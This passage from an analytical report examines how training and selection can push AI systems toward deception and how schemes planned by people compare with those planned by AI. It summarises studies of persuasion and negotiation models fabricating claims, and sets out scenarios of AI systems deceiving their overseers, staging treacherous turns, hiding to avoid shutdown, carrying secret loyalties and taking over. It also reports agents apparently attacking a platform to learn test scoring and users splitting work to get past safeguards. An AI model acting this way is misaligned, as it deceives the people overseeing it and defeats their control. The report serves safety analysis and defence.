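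Asking the service to check its own claims may not help much. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for a conviction in old criminal trials using only the evidence provided. They then asked the models whether each claim they had invented was true. The models accepted some of these claims, and did so more often when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately. Some of the fabrications therefore seem to have been honest mistakes, insofar as that term applies to a model.

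### Keeping the messages that sell

Now suppose the shop owner sends out 100 different marketing messages a month, each to 1,000 people. Five of the messages are misleading. An honest message persuades 4% of its readers to buy something and a misleading one persuades 6%, so the 95 honest messages bring in 3,800 orders and the five misleading ones bring in 300.

The owner doesn't read the messages closely. She asks a service to write next month's 100 messages in the same styles as this month's, using each style in proportion to the orders it brought in. The misleading messages brought in 300 of 4,100 orders, or 7.3%, so about seven of the next 100 messages will be misleading.

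Each round multiplies the ratio of misleading to honest messages by 1.5, because 6% is 1.5 times 4%. After *n* rounds the ratio is (5/95) × 1.5ⁿ.

| Rounds of selection | Misleading share | Average response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 37% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 87% | 5.7% |

After a year, most of the messages are misleading, although the owner never chose a misleading message over an honest one and has seen only the response rate improve.

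The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If misleading messages persuaded 4.4% of readers instead of 6%, their share after twelve rounds would be only 14%. The result also depends on which sales the owner counts. If a third of the customers persuaded by misleading messages returned the product, and she didn't count those sales, the 6% would fall to 4%. The misleading messages would then have no advantage, and their share would stay at 5%.

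*PieArena* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations between AI agents, provides some evidence that misleading messages do better in practice. Across 3,270 runs, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the deal, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the difference. Agents with better reputations than their opponents tended to get a smaller share, by about 1.8 points. These are correlations, but a company that kept the agents with the best deals would probably end up with more agents that lie.

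However, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that untrained models gained no advantage from lying. Five models bargained over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, only one side knew the other's limit, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. The better-informed agents were usually misleading. One seller willing to accept $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price just above cost. Yet on average, the better-informed side got less than half of the available gain.

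The researchers then trained agents to maximise their profit from the deals, with no separate reward for lying. The agents became stronger bargainers and less honest. When buyers and sellers were trained together, the deals favoured the sellers, and the two sides were worse off in total than before training. Lying may therefore become profitable only after an agent has practised it.

### Training models to win an audience

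In *Moloch's Bargain*, the best-known experiment on this kind of selection, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o mini played all 20, using a different short biography for each. The paper's two sample biographies describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

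In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model only on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the two versions. The researchers then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on new material and used GPT-4o to look for deceptive or unsupported claims.

The table gives the results for text feedback. Success means how far the trained model's share of the votes exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

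| Task | Model | Success | Texts with deceptive or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. El and Zou's abstract reports relative increases, which sound more dramatic. Its 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs some numbers that don't belong together. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from different training methods. The 4.9% gain in votes and the 22.3% rise in election disinformation came from different models.

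More importantly, deception can't explain most of the success. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were deceptive rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if those extra deceptive pitches had won every vote, they would have added less than 0.2 points to Llama's 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless GPT-4o missed many milder exaggerations. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 18 of 20 sales examples.

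The false claims may instead have been a side effect of a style that audiences liked. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Specific details make a pitch more vivid, and a model that learns to add them will sometimes add false ones. An operator could therefore select for misleading messages even if the false claims didn't make the messages more appealing.

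The test for disinformation was also narrow, since it checked only for numbers that were not in the source. It would catch a post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80, as one did, but not a post that blamed the wrong group for the attack.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in success persisted. On average, deceptive sales pitches became 18% more common, but election disinformation didn't change. The effect seems to depend on the audience as well as on competition.

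People also compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result with the simulated audience. But nobody had to buy anything, and the test doesn't show whether people liked the false claims in particular. A real customer who was promised a silicone case and received a plastic one might return it.

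### Stronger effects, and one null result

Wei and colleagues found a much larger effect in their experiment with criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and sent three messages to a larger model playing the juror. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how much the juror's belief in a conviction had risen by the end.

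Before training, the smaller of two prosecutor models raised a stubborn juror's belief in conviction from 10% to about 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised that belief to about 96%. But the prosecutors had also gone from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. In an 1804 case about a man's death during a ghost scare, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

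Wei and colleagues didn't tell the models to invent anything. Logical arguments also tended to go with larger changes in belief, so honest persuasion could earn rewards too, but the reward didn't distinguish it from fabrication. The fabrication carried over to simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which were not part of the training. The same model played the juror and looked for fabrications, so its blind spots could have affected both the reward and the count of fabrications.

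Even a careful operator who tells her services to be honest may not prevent deception. When Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden tactics in the prompt, the models used fewer of them at first but returned to them as training went on. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six ways of asking AI merchants to be honest in a competitive market. The merchants still fabricated product details in 43% to 93% of cases when the prompt pressed them to win. Only a warning about a reputation penalty made a substantial difference, and only for some models.

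The operator's rewards seem to matter more than her instructions. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each forbidden tactic, its use fell by more than half. The models also improved much less at persuasion, so an operator who watches only her sales might consider the honest version a failure.

Training on business results doesn't always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that 50 steps of such training raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which could have been chance. Fifty steps may have been too few, since Wei and colleagues used twice as many.

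### What Drexler expected from competition

Drexler anticipated this problem, although his report is best known for its reassuring view of AI services. In Section 14.7, he warns about "seductive" services that harm people who welcome them. He notes that companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to choose messages for their appeal, whether or not they are true. He sees enormous scope for advanced AI services to "please the people they harm", and doubts that policy can easily fix this, because regulators would have to overrule what people say they want.

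Drexler adds in Section 26.7 that nobody needs to intend the harm. Seductive behaviour could serve bad actors, but could also arise when developers compete for market share, much as news outlets compete for attention and food companies for appetite. He argues that human oversight doesn't solve this, because a system can give people what they think they want and still leave them worse off.

Elsewhere he suggests a partial remedy for advice services. Suppose a plan would earn a client £100,000 if she adopted it, and there is a 30% chance that she will. If developers train the adviser on the results it brings about, the plan scores £30,000 on average, and the adviser can double that to £60,000 by exaggerating the benefits until she is 60% likely to adopt it. If they instead train it on how well its plans would work once adopted, the plan scores £100,000 however likely she is to adopt it, so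 exaggerating gains nothing.

This wouldn't help the shop owner much, because her messages are meant to persuade people to buy, and she can't easily score them as if everyone had already bought. Drexler also concedes that if developers measure success by demand for an adviser's output, competition will favour advice that people like over advice that is good for them.

### Rewarding the whole campaign

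So far, the shop owner has judged each message by the orders it brings in that month. At the end of the year, she notices that she earns more from replacement filters than from purifiers. She pays a developer to retrain the message service, this time crediting each message with everything its readers spent over the following twelve months.

Suppose an honest message earns an average of £10 per buyer in January and £20 over the rest of the year. A misleading message says that an old filter releases dangerous mould, so customers must replace it every month. It puts some people off and earns only £8 in January, but it earns £60 over the rest of the year. The honest message therefore earns more in January, but the misleading one earns more over the whole year, at £68 compared with £30.

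The service still writes one message, stops and remembers nothing. But training now rewards it for giving up money in January to earn more in November, so what Carlsmith calls the "incentivized episode" has grown from a month to a year.

The retrained service might have learned only a habit, such as mentioning mould, or it might have acquired the aim of maximising the year's revenue. Its behaviour would look the same in either case until circumstances changed. If the owner stopped selling filters, for example, a service with the habit would still mention mould, while one with the aim would look for another way to make money.

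The owner might not even have to wait a year. Carlsmith describes a company that wants its AI to pursue long-term profit and rewards it immediately for actions that seem likely to produce that profit. The AI might learn only to impress whoever gives the reward. But if the company judges the actions well enough, the way to earn the most reward may be to actually pursue long-term profit. The company would then have created an aim that extends beyond the period over which training measured results, which bounded services were designed to avoid.

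Training on a whole year is difficult in practice because a customer's spending depends on the weather, prices and dozens of other messages, which makes the effect of any one message hard to measure. A large company could average over millions of customers, but a small shop has too few. If the owner instead compared several versions of the service at the end of each year and kept the best, the pressure might be weaker still. Carlsmith thinks such outer selection may have much less influence than direct training.

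No experiment seems to have trained a model on the results of a campaign lasting months. The Old Bailey experiment is a very small version of this, because the reward came only after the third message and so could reinforce a first message whose benefit came later.

A long-term pattern could also involve several services. For example, one service might write the messages, another set the discounts and a third choose which customers to contact. If the owner adjusts all three to raise annual revenue, each will adapt to what the others do, and together they might pursue revenue more persistently than any would alone. Drexler warns about this unintended agent-like behaviour in Section 14.8. He recommends studying such systems both as designs that engineers can make stable and transparent, and as if they were agents.

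In the same section, he says people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and that these present "particularly difficult problems". The shop owner has not built such an agent, but she gets a little closer each time she extends the period over which she rewards her services.

### Is it still a scheme?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares some deceptive models to a person who reads out a misleading script. The reader may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. The paper uses the term "functional deception" for misleading behaviour that gives a model some advantage, and warns against treating it as proof that the model devised a deceptive strategy itself. The shop owner's messages are an even less deliberate case, because nobody wrote the service's misleading script, which emerged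 from a year of sales figures.

A scheme normally includes an effort to hide something. The finance director would have to invent an excuse if a customer asked for proof of her bank balance, whereas the shop owner, if asked for the laboratory report, would look for it, fail to find it and correct the file. A single request for evidence can therefore end an unintended deception, if it reaches the owner and not just the reply service.

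If the operator learns that a claim is false and leaves it in place, the deception becomes deliberate. She might also suspect a problem and decide not to check, much as some people give a machine a broad goal so they don't have to ask it to lie.

Selection can also produce something that resembles concealment. Suppose two of the five misleading messages say the purifier is silent, and the other three say it removes 99% of pollen. Customers can hear that the first claim is false, so they complain and the owner deletes those messages. Nobody can check the pollen claim at home, so it stays. After a few rounds, the remaining falsehoods are ones that neither the customers nor the owner can easily detect, even though nobody tried to hide them.

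The timing of a treacherous turn is harder to imitate, because it depends on recognising a single opportunity that has never come up before. Software could learn from past sales that messages about pollen work best in spring, since spring comes every year and there are many customers to learn from, but past sales contain no information about an opportunity that is new. To recognise one, a system would need an aim and the ability to work out when acting on that aim would succeed.

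A service retrained on a whole year's revenue might acquire such an aim. It could then have a reason to keep the owner from correcting the product file, and the deception would no longer depend on her carelessness.

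## Is a scheme planned by a person as dangerous as one planned by an AI?

A finance director who hides a cash shortage for a year could send her lenders the same reports as an AI system that hides it for its own reasons. But the schemes would differ in who knew the truth and what it would take to end them.

The deception at the furniture company could be planned by a person or by an AI. In the first case, the director plans it and gives bounded services their tasks, as before. In the second, an honest director has handed all the reporting to one AI system. Training has left the system with the aim of keeping the company in business indefinitely, and it hides the shortage from her as well as from the lenders.

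| | The director plans | The AI system plans |
|---|---|---|
| People deceived | Lenders and staff | Lenders, staff and the director |
| Trust that the scheme exploits | The lenders' trust in the director | The director's trust in the system |
| How long the aim lasts | Until December, unless she gives up sooner | As long as the system or a copy of it keeps running |
| Quality of planning | Her own, plus any advice she can get | The system's own |
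| Copies acting together | As many services as she can direct | As many copies as it can run, without waiting for her |
| Effect of punishment | Prison might deter her | Prison means nothing, but shutdown would defeat the aim |

### Deceiving outsiders and deceiving overseers

When the director plans the deception, at least one person knows the true bank balance. A lender can question her, and she may lose her nerve and confess. When the AI system plans it, nobody knows, and the director would give a worried lender a sincere but wrong answer.

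The system could also corrupt the evidence people use to judge it, because in a treacherous turn it behaves well during testing and earns more trust with every test it passes. The director's report service has no hidden plan of its own, so it doesn't help her in this way.

Exposure would also have different effects. Lenders who catch one finance director lying don't stop trusting finance directors in general. But if thousands of companies used copies of the same AI system, all the copies might share the same aim. The deception could then be much larger, although a mistake by one copy could also expose the rest.

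A person might try to build an AI that deceives its overseers on her behalf. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls this a secret loyalty, in which the AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The paper treats this as closely parallel to scheming, except that a person creates the deception on purpose. It also distinguishes a secret loyalty from a planted trigger, which makes a model misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal AI would look for ways to help its hidden controller in any situation.

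An AI with a secret loyalty has an aim that outlasts its tasks, so an operator who uses only bounded AI services can't have such an AI. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because this would take a lot of technical work. They expected it to become much easier once AI could do that work.

### Why a person may be easier to stop

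A person can attend to only a few things at once, whereas many copies of an AI can run at the same time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that uses computation as efficiently as a human brain. They divide a forecast of the company's computing power, 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of the brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

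Suppose an operator controlled a million copies of an AI, and each finished one task a day that needed a minute of her attention. Working eight hours a day, she would need almost six years to deal with one day's output. So she would have to rely on fixed scripts or let the AI make more of the decisions, as some hackers already do. A million copies that shared a long-term aim wouldn't have to wait for her, though they would still have to coordinate.

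A human planner may need partners, who can disagree about money or lie about their results. The people behind the Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns apparently misled their superiors. Copies of one AI might avoid some of these problems if they really had the same aims.

The police can arrest a person, and the prospect of arrest stops many people from starting. Imprisoning the finance director would end her scheme, as her resignation would. But deterrence depends on who the schemer is. A government-backed hacking group has little reason to fear a foreign court, and scam managers may work where the police leave them alone.

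An AI with a long-term aim would also have something to lose, since it couldn't pursue the aim after being shut down. The threat of shutdown might make it cautious, but it would also give the AI a reason to hide. Threats can affect people in the same way, although many would give up a fraud rather than risk prison. An AI with only one aim would seem to have no reason to give it up.

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, judged superintelligent systems made of services significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than unified agents with unbounded goals. He was comparing two kinds of AI, not a dishonest operator with a dishonest AI, so his judgement only partly supports the view that a scheme planned by a person is less dangerous. The claim about people rests more on ordinary experience of fraud, in which the schemer usually wants money and needs banks,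 customers and a functioning society to enjoy it.

### Why it may be just as dangerous

An AI will scheme only if training gives it the wrong kind of aim, but a scheme led by a person doesn't require that training failure, because dishonest people already exist.

Davidson and colleagues argue that successful alignment, which means AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would reduce the danger of an AI pursuing its own aims but could let a few people align powerful systems to themselves. Better alignment might therefore make a dishonest leader's AI more dependable. If alignment failed and nobody noticed, the same leader might attempt a coup with systems that later seized power for themselves.

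Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenarios begin with a leader who wants a moderate amount of power rather than one with grand ambitions. They don't say how common such people are.

A person's limited planning ability also matters less if the AI services include strategic advice. In one report, a head of state asks AI advisers how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether those systems are loyal enough to support a coup. Working out who would take part is an important step in any coup, and guessing wrong can be fatal. A service that answered accurately would remove much of that risk, even if it did not seek power itself.

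Advice doesn't make everyone an equally good planner, though. The finance director would have to describe her real problem to get a useful answer, and a planning service might refuse to help or tell her to confess. If she broke the problem into innocent-looking questions, she would have to put the answers together herself. She would also have to recognise good advice, which is hard when she already believes that the export order will save her.

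### The loss of human accomplices

Large schemes have usually needed many people, any of whom might report what they know or refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues regard this as a crucial check on power. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to hide wrongdoing.

Another of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left their posts. A third official then carried out the order, but the public could see from the refusals that something was badly wrong.

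Even a small risk from each accomplice adds up. If a scheme needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance per year of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 36% after one year and less than 5% after three. With two people, the chance is 90% after one year and 74% after three. These numbers are invented, and real accomplices influence each other, but the example shows how much an operator could gain by replacing 18 people with services that won't go to the police.

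Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could let a leader replace nearly everyone, including soldiers, with systems loyal only to that leader. They don't expect this loyalty by default, since many people would want government and military systems to obey the law. But the rules for these systems could leave gaps. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction, even an unethical one that makes a later coup easier. In another, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first.

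Punishment also matters because it applies to subordinates as well as leaders. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers a president who orders soldiers to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, whatever immunity the president had. Law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted in the article, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" on officials. "AI henchmen", as the article calls them, would have no natural fear of punishment.

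*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents, especially those in government, to be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, and to refuse illegal orders. These refusals might replace some of the ones that human accomplices would have made, but an agent has to recognise that an order is illegal before it can refuse on those grounds. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have much less context than people by default, which would make them easier to fool.

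The finance director's report service could follow the law perfectly and still write all her reports, but an accountant who had worked at the company all year might well find out that the figures were false.

Operators still use human accomplices. The Indonesian romance scam had departments of staff, and the dating-app studio hired people for video calls. The fully automated coup in the report depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and on governments and armies using it widely.

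Losing people inside institutions could also matter even if nobody is plotting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that replacing human labour and thinking with AI, even in small steps, can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state.

### Which would do more harm if it succeeded?

If the aim is to renew a loan, a successful scheme does about the same damage whether a person or an AI planned it. At the other extreme, the aim is to take over a country or the world. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson compares takeover by humans with takeover by AI and leans towards the view in the title.

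He argues that AI systems are, on average, likely to behave better than people, because developers reward them for being helpful and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded people for being selfish. But the relevant comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would seize power. If an AI did so, its training would have failed badly, and the attempt to give it good values may have failed too. A person who did so would be more likely than average to be narcissistic or callous, and might also be vengeful or enjoy cruelty.

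The first part of this argument looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Davidson himself warned that future systems would get more of their training from automated tasks, which reward success but not necessarily kindness. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, apparently to learn how a test was scored, fits that warning. In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader also recalled that earlier discussions had judged a human takeover probably better in expectation than an AI takeover.

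Davidson announced the coups report in a post also called *AI-Enabled Coups*. He described the risk as comparable in importance to AI takeover, and said it would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad. A reader objected that, on those numbers, a human takeover might be good. The reader argued that if it would destroy 10% of the future's value but prevent an AI takeover that would destroy all of it, anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human takeover.

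The arithmetic is right, but a reply in the same discussion questioned whether a human takeover would prevent an AI one. Someone planning a coup has to trust AI systems to carry it out. She can't easily have people supervise them, because most people would oppose her and might betray her. So she would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

After such a coup, it might be hard to say whose scheme it had been. The AI systems might keep a leader in office because foreign governments preferred to deal with a person, while the leader believed she was in charge.

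### Would defenders have equally good services?

Drexler expects the people who face dangerous AI to have powerful AI on their side. In Section 29.5 of his report, he argues that superintelligent advisory and security services would change the whole strategic situation. Bostrom had described an AI with "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and social manipulation. He defines an agent as having a superpower only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An attacker could therefore be superintelligent but have no superpowers if its opponents had comparable services.

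Drexler adds that defenders could give their security systems far greater resources than any attacker had, and still leave strategic choices to people. In the preparation described in Chapter 32, one group of AI systems would design attacks while another designed defences, in simulations that deliberately favoured the attackers. Defenders would then deploy the best defences before a real threat appeared, and monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they couldn't trust.

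This reply to the danger of hostile AI agents works less well against a dishonest person. Physical surveillance that might reveal a secret weapons factory wouldn't show that a bank balance was £3 million instead of £5.5 million. A lender with an excellent advisory service might ask better questions, but only if something prompted her to ask.

The people best placed to run a large scheme may also be the ones in charge of the defences. Drexler assumes that preparation is "unopposed", which is reasonable if the threat is an AI that nobody has built yet, but less so if a member of the government preparing the defences wants to use them to stay in power.

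Some readers of Drexler have objected that the AI services he proposes could entrench whoever controls access to them. Suppose one country invents a much better computer chip and keeps it secret. Other countries might obtain the same AI software but lack chips fast enough to run it, so the balance of power that was supposed to deter aggression would disappear. Even if power were balanced, deterrence might fail if everyone's advisers agreed that whoever attacked first would win. And if security required constant surveillance, the few people with full access to the system could become almost impossible to remove.

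Drexler accepts part of this, writing in Section 34.3 that rapid progress based on private tools could concentrate strong capabilities in one leading group. He wants the security services to be impartial, but acknowledges that they raise questions about law and constitutional order that he doesn't try to answer. In Ngo's summary, Drexler also hopes that services will make coordination and surveillance easier, which would help prevent anyone from building dangerous agents. A government could use the same surveillance against its opponents.

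Davidson and colleagues give reasons to expect unequal access to the best AI systems, between companies and within them. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Inside a company, staff might lose access once AI had replaced them, while the chief executive kept it. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so groups with less money could often catch up within a year or two. Whether they catch up soon enough depends on how much the leader can do in the meantime.

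### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference is only one of degree if better services or more money could keep shrinking it. By this test, the quality of planning and the number of copies are differences of degree, because advice improves a person's plans and scripts let her direct more copies than she could supervise herself. Deterrence is also largely a matter of degree, since it already varies widely between a finance director and a state-backed hacker.

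The length of the aim is harder to classify. A person can plan for decades but eventually dies. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could have AI systems preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Those systems would then have long-term aims of their own, though chosen by a person, so bounded services alone couldn't extend a plan in this way.

A scheme planned by a person differs in kind from one planned by an AI. As long as the AI services really are bounded, a lasting deliberate scheme needs a person who knows its purpose, and it ends when nobody is left to continue it. An AI with its own aim can deceive everyone involved, including the person who is supposed to turn it off.

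How much protection comes from the plan depending on a person is determined by whether anyone can remove that person. If the person runs a company, its lenders can do so by calling in a loan. If the person is a head of state whose army consists of loyal machines, perhaps nobody can.

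## Who could notice the scheme, and what could limit it?

The finance director's lenders have no reason to act against her until someone realises she is lying. When a scheme consists of many short tasks, most of those who might notice it see only one part, which may look ordinary.

| Observer | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI service | One task and the material that comes with it | Earlier tasks, the true facts, and any knowledge of how the operator uses the result |
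| AI provider | The requests from one set of accounts | Work done by hand or with other companies' models, and most of what happens to the output |
| Publishing platform | The finished messages and the accounts that post them | The instructions behind the messages |
| Victim | One relationship | The operator's other relationships and real purpose |
| Colleague | Part of the operator's conduct | Whatever the operator keeps private |

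The AI developer and the platforms see largely different parts of a scheme. Anthropic describes a person in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories to support a political party, for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The platforms had the videos but did not have the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic had seen the remark, but it could not identify all the channels that carried the results.

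An organisation can hide a scheme even from colleagues who know the operator personally. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. At the furniture company, a clerk who pays the suppliers might see the true bank balance every morning but never see the lenders' report.

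### How much does it help to compare notes?

The finance director's four services produced 48 outputs in a year. Suppose a reader has an independent 2% chance of recognising each one as false. The probability that the reader misses all 48 is 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38%, so the reader has about a 62% chance of noticing at least one.

One suspicious document may not be enough to act on, because honest companies make mistakes too. Suppose an observer who sees all 48 documents will act only after noticing two suspicious ones. The probability of noticing none is 38%, and the probability of noticing exactly one is 48 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁷, or about 37%. That leaves about a 25% chance that the observer will act.

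Now suppose four people share the reading. One sees the 12 reports, another the 12 forecasts, a third the 12 replies and a fourth the 12 staff notices, and they never compare notes. Each has about a 2.3% chance of noticing two or more, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.977⁴, or 9%. Dividing the reading has cut the chance of action from 25% to 9%, although the documents and the readers' skill are the same.

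The 2% is only an illustration, and real errors are not independent. The director's reports and forecasts depend on the same false cash figure, so a reader who accepts one will probably accept the others. If the reader always accepted or doubted each month's four outputs together, they would have 12 chances to notice something instead of 48, and the probability of noticing anything would drop from 62% to 22%. But someone who doubts the January report will read the February one more carefully, which raises the chance of noticing something.

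Waiting for a second suspicious document also protects honest people. Suppose each of an honest director's documents has a 1% chance of looking false. An observer who acted on the first suspicious document would wrongly accuse about 38% of honest directors over the year, while one who waited for a second would wrongly accuse about 8%.

Comparing accounts helps only if they contain different facts. A lender who asked the staff about the late payments would hear the same story about new accounting software and feel reassured. The lenders would learn more from the bank statement than from comparing the director's documents with each other. Propagandists deliberately repeat one story through several outlets. According to Anthropic, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write stories that a series of others then repeated, so that the stories seemed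 independently confirmed.

### Services that decline to deceive

A provider could train its services to refuse any request for a misleading output, whatever the purpose. Operators would then have to write the lies themselves or find another service. This would limit requested deception without anyone having to work out what the operator was planning.

The evidence from real cases is mixed. In one hacking case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller sessions. In another case, Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's operator asked Claude for an invented dossier. Claude identified the dossier as political defamation and refused some of the requests, but the operator kept working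 towards the same result.

Sometimes the request contains no visible lie. A Russian buyer used Claude to help obtain goods with civilian and military uses while concealing the recipient from suppliers. Anthropic says such cases are particularly hard to prevent because the individual requests seem mundane, such as asking for a price or looking up a supplier.

A model's refusal may not stop the scheme. When ChatGPT declined to plan the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found that the campaign had little effect, since none of its YouTube videos had more than four views. The refusal might have deprived the operators of a better plan, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the operators reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days.

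Strict rules against deceptive tasks can also hinder people with good reasons to ask for something false. A novelist may need convincing letters from a fictional swindler. A security company may send its client's staff a fake phishing email to see who clicks the link. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude looked much like those of an ordinary companion app, so a rule strict enough to block the studio might also have blocked honest role-play.

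Providers could make exceptions for fiction and security work, but they would then have to judge the purpose again, usually without enough information to do so. Anthropic similarly argues that in biology, where the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon, only trusted users should get the most powerful capabilities, because automated filters can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas. A security company could probably prove that it is genuine, but it would be strange to demand the same proof from everyone who wants to write a crime story.

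None of this would trouble the finance director much, because she supplies the false bank balance herself and asks only for a clear report.

### Reviewing an operator's conduct over time

A provider can also look at many requests from the same operator together. This brings it closer to the single observer in the example, who saw all 48 documents. Operators often tell the service more than they tell anyone else. Anthropic describes three Iranian propaganda operations whose members took care to hide their locations but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and jobs. OpenAI found that the operators of the campaign against American data centres had asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed their concerns about security.

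Published cases show that this kind of review can find schemes that no single request reveals, though not how many it misses.

It would also work less well for some schemes than for others. An operator who keeps a list of victims in the service leaves plenty of evidence for a reviewer. The finance director's documents agree with one another, and a provider that read all 48 would still not know how much money was in the bank. The provider might more easily catch a less careful liar, whose reports contradicted each other.

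A provider can review a scheme as a whole only if it can link its parts. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts, each of which would have shown a small part of the work. Bans may not keep an operator away for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days.

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy, because review over time requires a provider to keep people's requests and sometimes to have staff read them. Some customers use services that keep no record of the content. This could protect a law firm's clients or a journalist's sources, but the virology platform used such a service too. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biological capabilities. Retaining every business letter would be much harder to justify, because most pose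 no comparable danger.

Reviewers will also accuse innocent people, perhaps often, because serious schemes are rare. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, 100 of which are running a lasting deception. A review that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be guilty. These invented figures suggest why a flag should lead to a closer look and not directly to a ban.

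Anthropic's searches of this kind have turned up mostly ordinary work. It examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. In another investigation, it linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for attack drones, but eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

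### Sharing findings between companies

Reviewing one company's records won't reveal a scheme that is spread across several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that more and more of the operators OpenAI caught seemed to be using several AI models. The dating-app studio did this too. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies involved and gave Apple and Google details about the apps.

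In the arithmetic above, sharing information turns four separate observers into one and raises the chance of action from 9% to as much as 25%. Sharing could help even more when the companies hold different kinds of information. An AI company may have the script for a romance scam while a messaging company has complaints from victims, and together these are much stronger evidence than two copies of the script.

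There is good evidence that companies share information and some evidence that this leads to discoveries, since OpenAI found the Poipet scam network by working with WhatsApp. There is less evidence about how this sharing affects the schemes. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dating apps disappeared from the stores or how many of their users learned the truth.

Sharing makes mistakes more harmful. If one provider wrongly identifies a novelist as a fraudster, she loses one account, but if it passes on her name and the other providers trust its judgement, she could lose access to all of them. Companies would also be exchanging information about customers who have not been convicted of anything and may never find out why they were refused. They can reduce this harm by sharing evidence about a scheme, such as the address of a fake website, so that each company can check it.

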